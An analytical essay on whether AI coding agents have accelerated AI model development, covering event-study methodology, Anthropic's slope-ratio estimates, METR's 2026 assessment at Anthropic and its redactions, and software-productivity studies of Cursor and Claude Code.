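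1. Over months or years, research projects across OpenAI produce improvements that will go into its coding models.
2. In mid-December 2025, OpenAI releases GPT-5.2-Codex.
3. During December, by Brockman's account, agentic tools go from writing a fifth of code to writing four-fifths.
4. While GPT-5.3-Codex is still in development, staff use early versions of it to debug its training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results.
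5. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI releases the finished model. It scores 77.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in the terminal, up from 64 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it gains only 0.4 points.

GPT-5.3-Codex builds directly on the coding and reasoning abilities of the GPT-5.2 models. Those models could have caused both the December adoption and most of the February gain in scores, even if adoption contributed nothing to the gain. An analyst who knew only about the adoption and the scores might still conclude that agents had improved the model within two months.

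The timing supports this reading, since two months is less than the shortest lead time estimated earlier, about four months. OpenAI attributes the recent improvements to those longer projects, though it adds that Codex was speeding them up.

The fourth step is a faster route, however, because an agent that finds a fault in a training run can improve the model in that same run, without waiting for the next generation. OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's examples, which come from a product launch, show what kind of help the model gave but not how much time it saved.

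Staff used GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, so an analyst who treats the release date as the start of adoption could also mistake the model's early effect on research for anticipation.

### Why a flat earlier trend is weak reassurance

Tests for a pre-existing trend can fail to detect one. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) measured how much this matters. Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in leading economics journals and could rerun the analysis for 12. For each of the 12, he calculated how steep a trend could be and still go undetected half the time.

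In the worst case, such a trend would bias the result by more than the estimated effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24 percent of the time. His sample includes only published papers, so it may overrepresent studies with weak checks.

The check is even weaker for AI models because there are so few of them. By the earlier calculation, the standard error of a change in slope is about 3.3 points a year with a year of frontier scores on each side of a date. A test that compares the slopes in the two years before adoption would therefore miss a difference of 6.5 points a year half the time. The expected effect of agents from spring 2025 was about one point a year.

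Passing the check can make the bias worse. If progress is already accelerating before the event, the earlier trend will look flat mainly when the last models before the event happen to score low, and those low scores also make the later rise look steeper. Roth found that, in most of the papers he examined, the bias was larger among simulated results that passed the check than among all simulated results.

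He also warns that the check does especially badly when a trend steepens over time, as AI progress may be doing. If the rate of progress grows by 20 percent a year, it might be 10 and 12 points in the two years before an event and 14.4 and 17.3 in the two years after it. The 2-point increase before the event is too small to detect, but the averages before and after would give a slope ratio of 1.44 even if the event had no effect.

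Roth (2024) notes that economists find an event-study plot more convincing when it bends sharply near the event, because a steady trend can't explain such a bend. Coding agents are unlikely to produce one. Even if agents did start writing most code in December 2025, lead times of 4 to 12 months would spread the effect from April to December 2026.

### Bounding the effect

An analyst can ask how much the earlier trend would have to drift to explain the result, instead of asking whether it was flat. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) develops a method for doing this in studies with a comparison group, but the basic arithmetic also works for a single series.

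Suppose a developer's models gain 13 points in one year, 15 in the next and 20 in the year after agents take effect. The simple estimate of the effect is 20 − 15 = 5 points a year. But the yearly gain had already risen by 2 points before agents took effect, so it might have changed again without them.

One option is to assume that the later drift was at most M̄ times as large as the earlier one, in either direction:

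effect = between 5 − 2·M̄ and 5 + 2·M̄

Rambachan and Roth suggest an M̄ of 1 as a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after adoption. At that value, the effect is between 3 and 7 points. The range includes zero once M̄ reaches 2.5. An analyst can report this threshold and let readers judge whether a drift that large is plausible.

The other option is to assume that the drift continued at roughly the same pace. The rate without agents would then have been about 17, give or take M points:

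effect = between 3 − M and 3 + M

This option suits slow, smooth changes, while the first suits sudden shocks like those AI has had. Reasoning models raised the frontier's rate of progress from about 6 to 14 points a year. If that increase counts as the earlier drift, an M̄ of 1 allows other causes to add 8 more points a year after agents are adopted. The analysis could then rule out a zero effect only if agents added more than 8 points a year, and by the earlier formula even a labour uplift of 4 adds only 7.5. An analyst who wants a tighter range has to argue that no advance as large as reasoning models arrived at the same time as agents.

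These ranges also leave out the noise in the scores, and the full method widens them to account for it. With a standard error of 3.3, the estimate of 5 points would have a 95 percent interval from −1.5 to 11.5 before allowing for any drift.

The method also assumes that there was no anticipation, so it treats all earlier movement as bias. If the early rise from 13 to 15 came from preparing for agents, it belongs to their effect, and subtracting it is a mistake. The same three figures support four different answers:

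| Explanation | Rate without agents in the final year | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The early rise was a one-off unrelated to agents | 15 | 5 |
| The early rise was a trend that would have continued | 17 | 3 |
| Staff were preparing for agents | 13 | 7 |
| Another advance sped up progress and led staff to adopt agents | 20 | 0 |

To choose between these rows, the analyst would need records of what staff worked on before agents arrived and why they started using agents, rather than more precise scores.

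## The measurements made at Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders mostly see released models and their scores on tests that anyone can run. Anthropic also has unreleased models, internal tests and records of what its researchers did. During 2026 it published several estimates of whether its progress had sped up, and that summer it invited METR to examine the evidence.

### A line through eight models

Anthropic introduced its slope ratio in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The calculation uses about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Each model gets the score of its best configuration. Anthropic then keeps only those of its own models that beat all their predecessors, fits one line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

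The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 has the most useful figures. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month of progress, which Anthropic considers normal scatter.

With a single high score at the end, the slope ratio depends mostly on where the second line starts. Suppose every earlier model was exactly on the 13.6-point line, and the new line runs straight from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview. If T is the time between them in years, then

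slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

| New line starts at | Days before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 1.8 |

One unusual model is therefore enough to produce a range about as wide as Anthropic's own, 1.86 to 4.3.

Counting only record-setting models also makes a lucky score more influential. The ratio excludes Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said in May also did not advance the frontier. A model that scores too high by chance enters the series and can keep later models out, while one that scores too low may never enter.

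Anthropic was fairly open about these weaknesses. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and said it didn't know whether later models would continue the steeper slope. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the next system card, Mowshowitz took the fact that Opus 4.7 fell on the old line as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. In June, Anthropic described the research abilities of the next model in the class, Mythos 5, as "on the expected trendline of improvement".

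### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The April system card therefore focused on whether AI had caused a doubling, rather than on the broader question of whether agents had helped. It argued that the Mythos Preview gain did not reflect such a doubling.

The main evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, and Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail about these than it published. It had also followed up early claims about Mythos Preview's own research contributions. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias because it focused on the positive claims. Checking positive claims can correct exaggerations but won't find contributions that nobody noticed.

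None of this rules out a speed-up below 2. Staff estimated their uplift from Mythos Preview at about 4, which by the formula given earlier would make total progress 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Their estimate was for work done with Mythos Preview, so any such effect would appear in later models. The April argument could therefore be right about Mythos Preview without being much of a guide to progress in the rest of the year.

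Anthropic also asked 18 staff members whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50 percent chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

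METR had objected to that kind of follow-up in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines the argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could give was that the model was "unlikely" (a chance below 50 percent) to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

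METR's other objection matters more for measuring acceleration. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace researchers, but AI could speed up progress a great deal without replacing them. METR gave the example of agents that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. It recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs over time. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of outside evidence such as its own tests of the model.

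### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that the company's new risk report mentioned signs of acceleration in automated research. In the report's public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

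METR had access to the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

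Available measurements are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The wording mattered because a doubling is also the policy's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

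The August estimate is hard to reconcile with the April one. In April, Anthropic calculated that AI would double the pace of progress only if staff uplift were roughly ten times what it observed. In August, it thought it was close to that doubling. Yet staff estimates of uplift only tripled between April and November, from about 4 to about 12. Either the April calculation overstated the uplift needed, the August estimate was too high, or something besides staff productivity was speeding up the work.

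Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also estimated the speed-up in two system cards, at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They also saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company's own analyses of AI speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

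Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR presumably had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

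The 95 percent interval does not account for uncertainty about METR's analytic choices. When METR varied them, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would add only a point or two a year to the old trend, which is too small to distinguish from no change with so few models.

The ratio is 1.4, rather than 1.9, when the calculation includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The competitors' scores would then be a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress, and 1.9 could still be about right. The other developers are not a proper comparison group under either explanation, because they had adopted coding agents too.

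METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the ratio is 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, leaving 0.18 for everything else. METR thought that other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

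### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

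The redactions affect the explanation more than the trend. Readers can't rerun the internal benchmarks, but they can see the AECI scores on a chart and fit their own lines to them, as dprkay did. However, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic also redacted the details of the non-AI factors in late 2025 and METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The 80 percent figure is therefore the judgement of informed people, who have not published a calculation to support it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also notes that METR cited no decisive evidence.

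Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them. But publication would at least let outsiders check whether the evidence favours AI as strongly as METR believes.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have wanted a high or a low estimate. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Evidence of acceleration supports that call. But it would be awkward for the company to cross a threshold in its own safety policy. Because these motives conflict, readers can't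 correct for them by adjusting the estimate in one direction.

### A step, a steeper line or both

An event study of coding agents requires a lasting change of slope, but one exceptional model can also steepen a fitted line. Suppose AECI scores rise by 15 points a year, apart from a single jump of 5.8 points, the size of Mythos Preview's, in April 2026. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from October 2025 to October 2026 would rise by 23.7 points a year, an apparent slope ratio of 1.6. If the line has to start where the old trend ended, the ratio is 1.4. The jump would produce about half to two-thirds of the increase that METR found, without any lasting acceleration.

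This explanation is hard to reject using only the public models. Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes that one could argue from those models for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. He thinks the internal models on METR's chart rule that out, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend.

The refits by dprkay support a similar conclusion. With a jump included, the ratio is smaller than METR's but still well above 1.

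| Fit to Anthropic's AECI scores | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, new slope from October 2025 | 1.9 |
| dprkay, jump and new slope at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

dprkay's later slopes cover less than seven months. If AECI scores were as uncertain as those on the public index, and new records as frequent, the standard error of the change in slope would be about 5.6 points a year. A ratio of 1.63 means an increase of about 9.5 points on a slope of 15, or 1.7 standard errors. That makes continued acceleration more likely than not, but a single step followed by a few lucky scores remains possible. dprkay also raises the possibility that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match what people expected.

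Very few models can be used to distinguish a one-time jump in scores from a faster rate of progress, and two of the internal ones add little. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay suspects that each is another version of the corresponding public model, with the same pretraining. If so, they are hardly independent evidence. The case for a lasting change relies heavily on the remaining internal models, which outsiders can't test.

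When the Mythos models are excluded, the line fitted to recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. If Opus keeps gaining at that rate, it will soon overtake the larger Mythos models unless they speed up too. One explanation is that Anthropic used Mythos to train Opus, a technique called distillation, and that Opus was catching up. dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation.

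Scores published after METR finished are a partial check on its figure. Anthropic's best score on the ECI rose 1.8 times as fast in 2026 (up to Claude Fable 5.2 in November) as in 2025. That is close to METR's figure, although both numbers include the Mythos jump. OpenAI's rate rose by almost the same factor. Agents may have helped both companies, since OpenAI's researchers also began to use them heavily in 2026, but both may equally have benefited from some other advance.

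### The date and the delay

METR split the series at October 2025, but no known step in Anthropic's adoption of coding agents happened then. Half of the company's engineers had started using Claude Code eleven months earlier. Claude led under 1 percent of research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.

The delay is plausible for Claude Code's first wave of use. With a lead time of 4 to 12 months, a break in October 2025 would have a cause between October 2024 and June 2025, which includes both the internal rollout and the public launch. The size of the break is harder to explain, because agents that raised researchers' productivity by a factor of 1.3 in early 2025 would have made total progress only about 1.07 times as fast, and 1.3 is probably too high.

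Heavy use in 2026 could explain a large effect, but not one that began in October 2025. If an increase in agent-led research between February and August took at least four months to affect the scores, its first effects would appear in June 2026 at the earliest, and most would come after METR's data ended. Some improvements may affect the scores sooner, because staff use early versions of a model on that model's own training. Even so, the largest AI effect should be in the last few months of the series, where the slope is hardest to measure.

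METR's view that other factors contributed early on and AI now dominates fits this timing. But the slope ratio could then stay constant at 1.9 only if the other factors faded as AI's contribution grew. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. For the total to stay at 1.9, the contribution of the other factors would have to fall from 0.7 to 0.2 of the old rate over the same six months, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

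A slope that steepened over the year would not require such a coincidence. dprkay currently guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times that old rate only recently. The AECI scores are too few and too noisy to distinguish a gradual change from a single break. This matters because a rate that is still rising suggests that the next few models will beat the current trend, whereas a constant rate would continue it.

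METR's baseline includes almost a year in which engineers used Claude Code, so any early gains from agents raise the baseline slope and make the ratio slightly too small. The baseline also starts six months before the first reasoning models. Slow progress in those months would make the ratio too large, but Anthropic's public scores show no sign of it, with gains of 14 points in both 2024 and 2025.

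### Compute, hiring and the redacted factor

METR's confidence about training compute removes one of the strongest rival explanations, though perhaps not completely. dprkay wondered why METR hadn't allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, then suggested that METR's statement might apply only to the change of slope. In that case, a larger training run could still explain the jump. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as Anthropic's earlier trend would predict, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less. The Opus models would then look weak beside Mythos Preview even without any acceleration in compute.

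Training compute is also different from the compute that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli expects to grow along with their productivity. He uses Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration and both inputs rose by the same factor, labour would account for 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent of the acceleration on a log scale, and experiment compute for the other 36 percent. This matches his conclusion that AI's direct share is below half. That conclusion does not contradict METR if Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, but it matters for estimating how fast progress would be with the same chips.

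Hiring is a weaker candidate. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. However, Anthropic's total staff grew more slowly after 2024 than before. A few exceptional recruits could still matter more than the headcount suggests.

The most serious gap in the evidence is a redacted factor. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. It could be a new training method, like the one behind reasoning models in 2024, or many other things. METR knows what the factor is and still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, which is some evidence that AI is the main cause. But the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time is clearly false for late 2025, and for 2026, readers have only METR's estimate of how far off it is.

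Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI contributed less than METR thinks, something else must explain why progress has become faster. Either other inputs, such as hiring and experiment compute, grew much faster than before, or the same research effort now yields more progress, or both.

### Which came first at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits the pattern in which progress leads to adoption. Researchers found a better method, largely without AI, and it produced a much stronger model. Staff started using the model, and the amount of code they merged rose sharply. If the model then sped up their research, AI caused the faster progress after Mythos Preview but not the initial jump in capability. METR's single line from October 2025 combines that jump with the progress that followed.

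dprkay's fits separate them, at least roughly, since they put the jump in one term and the later slope in another. By that reading, 1.63 or 1.69 is a better estimate of what agents might have contributed than 1.9. It is still an upper estimate unless nothing else sped up progress after April. It could also miss part of AI's effect, because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may have helped to build Mythos Preview in small ways that the interviews did not pick up.

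There is no public evidence on whether Anthropic's researchers postponed work before the stronger agents arrived. They knew the agents were coming because early versions of each model circulate inside the company. A team expecting Mythos in a few weeks might well have delayed some tedious jobs, and finishing them afterwards would exaggerate the later slope. The gain is so large that such delays probably explain only a little of it.

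### What forecasters made of the result

The assessment changed the minds of people who had expected a much smaller effect. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their group's own scenario of rapid automation. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. The member who had expected the fastest progress previously gave only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029.

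The new forecasts rely on METR's explanation as well as its measurement. If a human discovery or a larger training run produced most of the gain, extrapolating a feedback loop from it would be a mistake. Lifland and colleagues did try other methods, and one that assumes recent progress continues with no further speed-up from automation also gives a date around the end of 2027. They call the METR report the biggest influence on their change of view.

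Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, is more cautious about a runaway loop. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its detailed analysis is among the material Anthropic redacted.

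Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its stock-market filing at the start of November, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The version of the policy in force since July sets two conditions. Progress must be, or Anthropic must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs.

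The condition about the cause is easy to satisfy because it requires only that AI is a plausible explanation. METR's judgement is enough for that, even if the 80 percent figure is too high. It is less clear whether the condition about speed is met. METR's best estimate of the ratio is 1.9 and the estimate for all developers is 1.4, but both describe tasks with clear answers, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall. Any ratio in METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would be a large acceleration, but only part of that range satisfies the policy.

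## Studies with known adoption dates, and what a developer could record

METR could not compare Anthropic with a frontier developer that had no coding agents. Ordinary software work offers better comparisons, because thousands of programmers and projects adopted the same tools at different times and some never did. Researchers can also date each adoption from usage logs or from files the tools leave behind. Their studies show what an event study can establish under these better conditions and which problems remain.

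### Cursor in open-source projects

Projects that use the code editor Cursor often store a configuration file for it, and their history shows when someone first added that file. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identifies 806 open-source projects with such a file on the code-hosting site GitHub, most of which added it between August 2024 and March 2025. It compares them with 1,380 projects that never added one but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active over the previous six months.

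In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29 percent, while the number of commits (saved sets of changes) barely changed. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30 percent and a measure of code complexity rose by 42 percent, and these increases lasted.

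The two groups followed similar trends from six to two months before adoption. He and colleagues left out the month just before adoption because programmers may have tried Cursor before adding the file. The file shows that someone in the project tried Cursor, but not that everyone kept using it. Since the comparison projects may have used other AI tools, the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025.

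An analyst who looked at only the first two months would have reported a very large gain in speed, but the gain later faded. He et al. estimate that code complexity would have to triple to cancel it, so messier code can't be the whole reason. They think many people also got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Staff at AI developers have used agents more and more, so the fading probably doesn't apply to them, though the early burst might.

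### A firm that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, including logs of when each person used Cursor or Claude Code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The main analysis covers the 564 people who were active for at least three months, of whom 451 adopted a tool and 113 never did.

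The order would make a poor event date, even though its date is known exactly. Output rose by only about 10 percent after the order once the analysis accounts for each person's own adoption. Most of the gain followed a developer's first use of AI, starting at about 12 percent and growing over the following months. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

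The raw 2.09-fold increase is also larger than AI's effect, because it includes changes that affected everyone in the same month, whether or not they used the tools. After removing those changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, which is about half of the total growth on a log scale. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is likewise a raw figure, with no comparison group of colleagues outside the rollout.

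### When early adopters are a bad comparison

Staggered adoption gives the analyst many events instead of one, but the usual regression can badly misestimate the tool's effect if that effect grows with time. Suppose two teams would each produce 100 units a quarter without AI, and the tool adds 10 units in a team's first quarter of use and 30 in its second.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
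|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, adopts in quarter 2 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Team B, adopts in quarter 3 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

When team A adopts, its output rises by 10 and team B's stays flat, so the comparison gives the correct effect of 10. When team B adopts, its output also rises by 10, but team A's rises by another 20 because its staff are still getting better with the tool. Using team A as the comparison gives an effect of 10 − 20 = −10, as if the tool had reduced output. The usual regression combines the two comparisons and gives zero.

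The economists Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed in 2021 that mixing adopters in this way can also distort an event-study plot, including the estimates for the period before adoption. Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing each adopter only with people who haven't adopted yet. However, this comparison group shrinks as adoption spreads, and in the example nobody is left in it in the third quarter.

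At the company with the target, the estimate depends a great deal on the method:

| Method | Rise in a developer's pull requests after adoption |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for all months after the order | 42% |
| Separate adjustment for each calendar month | 22% |
| Comparison only with people yet to adopt, Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Comparison only with people yet to adopt, Borusyak method | 14%, weakly significant |

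In the two-team example, the newer methods would raise the estimate, but here they lowered it. He and colleagues explain that these methods treat the company's steep rise in early 2026 as a change that would have happened without AI. If so, they understate AI's effect. Some of the people recorded as never adopting may also have used AI, since the company's own agents left no usage records and AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests by the end. But automated code review also spread during those months and may have helped everyone. The evidence that the tools raised output is fairly strong, but the size of the gain could be anywhere in the table's range.

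Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago also studied Cursor's agent and found an effect near the top of that range. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that organisations using the agent by default merged 39 percent more pull requests than similar organisations, with no significant rise in changes that someone later had to undo. The study compared 24 organisations with only eight others.

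### From more code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate step toward a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output through to release for more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 or coding agents in 2025. They suspected that many apparent non-adopters used AI privately, so they matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when such tools were rare or didn't exist. This keeps hidden AI use out of the comparison group but, unlike a same-year comparison, doesn't remove the effects of other changes specific to 2025.

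People often try a new tool when they start a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two products without AI, the paid GitHub Pro subscription and the software-packaging tool Docker. Activity jumped after adoption of both products, but there was no lasting increase for GitHub Pro and one of about 23 percent for Docker. For coding agents working under supervision, commits were still 109 percent higher 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

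The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents.

| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Among people who adopted supervised agents, the gain in releases was 29 percent for Claude Code users and about zero for Codex users, though the two groups may differ in other ways. More new apps have appeared in app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen.

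Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, that next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage gain at the next stage from a 1 percent gain at the earlier one. As before, σ measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case extra code and human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is low. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Eight times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by the same percentage, to the nearest percent.

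The formula probably overstates the limit at a company like Anthropic, because people who write less code by hand can spend more time reviewing and planning. In Kwa's calculation, which allows for this shift, eight times as much code implies an uplift of about 2.5. The difference between the two results shows how much the uplift depends on whether staff can move to the new bottleneck.

The studies differ on why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, the effect levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. The first autocomplete users, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. At the company with the target, He and colleagues found that the gain grew as each person used AI more. They could not separate the effects of different models,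 and a made-up model release in August 2025 showed an "effect" as large as those of the real releases.

August 2025 was a poor choice for that test, because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the first week of the month. But Opus 4.1 was a modest update, so an effect as large as Opus 4.5's suggests that the analysis mostly measured the general rise in AI use. A model's release date is therefore a risky event date even when a company has detailed usage logs. The logs did not show which model each person was using, but He and colleagues think that even this information would probably not have separated the effects, because people took up each new model over several months while their use of AI was also rising.

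### What carries over to AI research

The drop in gains from code to finished software probably carries over to model development in some form, because building a model also requires work that agents can't yet do alone, such as review. At the company with the target, pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 but reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Anthropic has also reported that review is a bottleneck.

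The effect probably also depends on the age of the code. AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. Research experiments often use small, new programs, so agents may help researchers more than they help engineers who maintain a large product.

The sizes of these estimates do not apply to AI developers. Researchers who design twice as many experiments need the computing power to run them, whereas a programmer can merge another pull request without more chips. A 30 percent rise in software releases also does not measure how much better each release is, and the outcome that matters for an AI developer is how quickly its models improve. Cursor's users don't train the models inside Cursor, so these studies can't detect a feedback loop in which better models help their developers improve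 them faster.

An AI developer would also struggle to make the same comparisons. Half of Anthropic's engineers took up Claude Code within five days, which leaves only a few days when some had the tool and others didn't, far too short a time to see an effect on research.

### Trials a developer could run

A developer could create its own comparison group by controlling who gets a new tool first. Since its staff already use coding agents, it would have to test the next agent or model against the current one.

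| Design | Outcome | Comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give teams access in random order | Efficiency improvements that each team gets into a training run | Teams still waiting | Effects that spread between teams |
| Give a random half of researchers a new internal model early | Time to finish tasks that they listed beforehand | Researchers using the previous model | Waiting for access, or borrowing it |
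| Study outages and withdrawals | Experiments started per day | Staff whose tools still work | Catching up afterwards |

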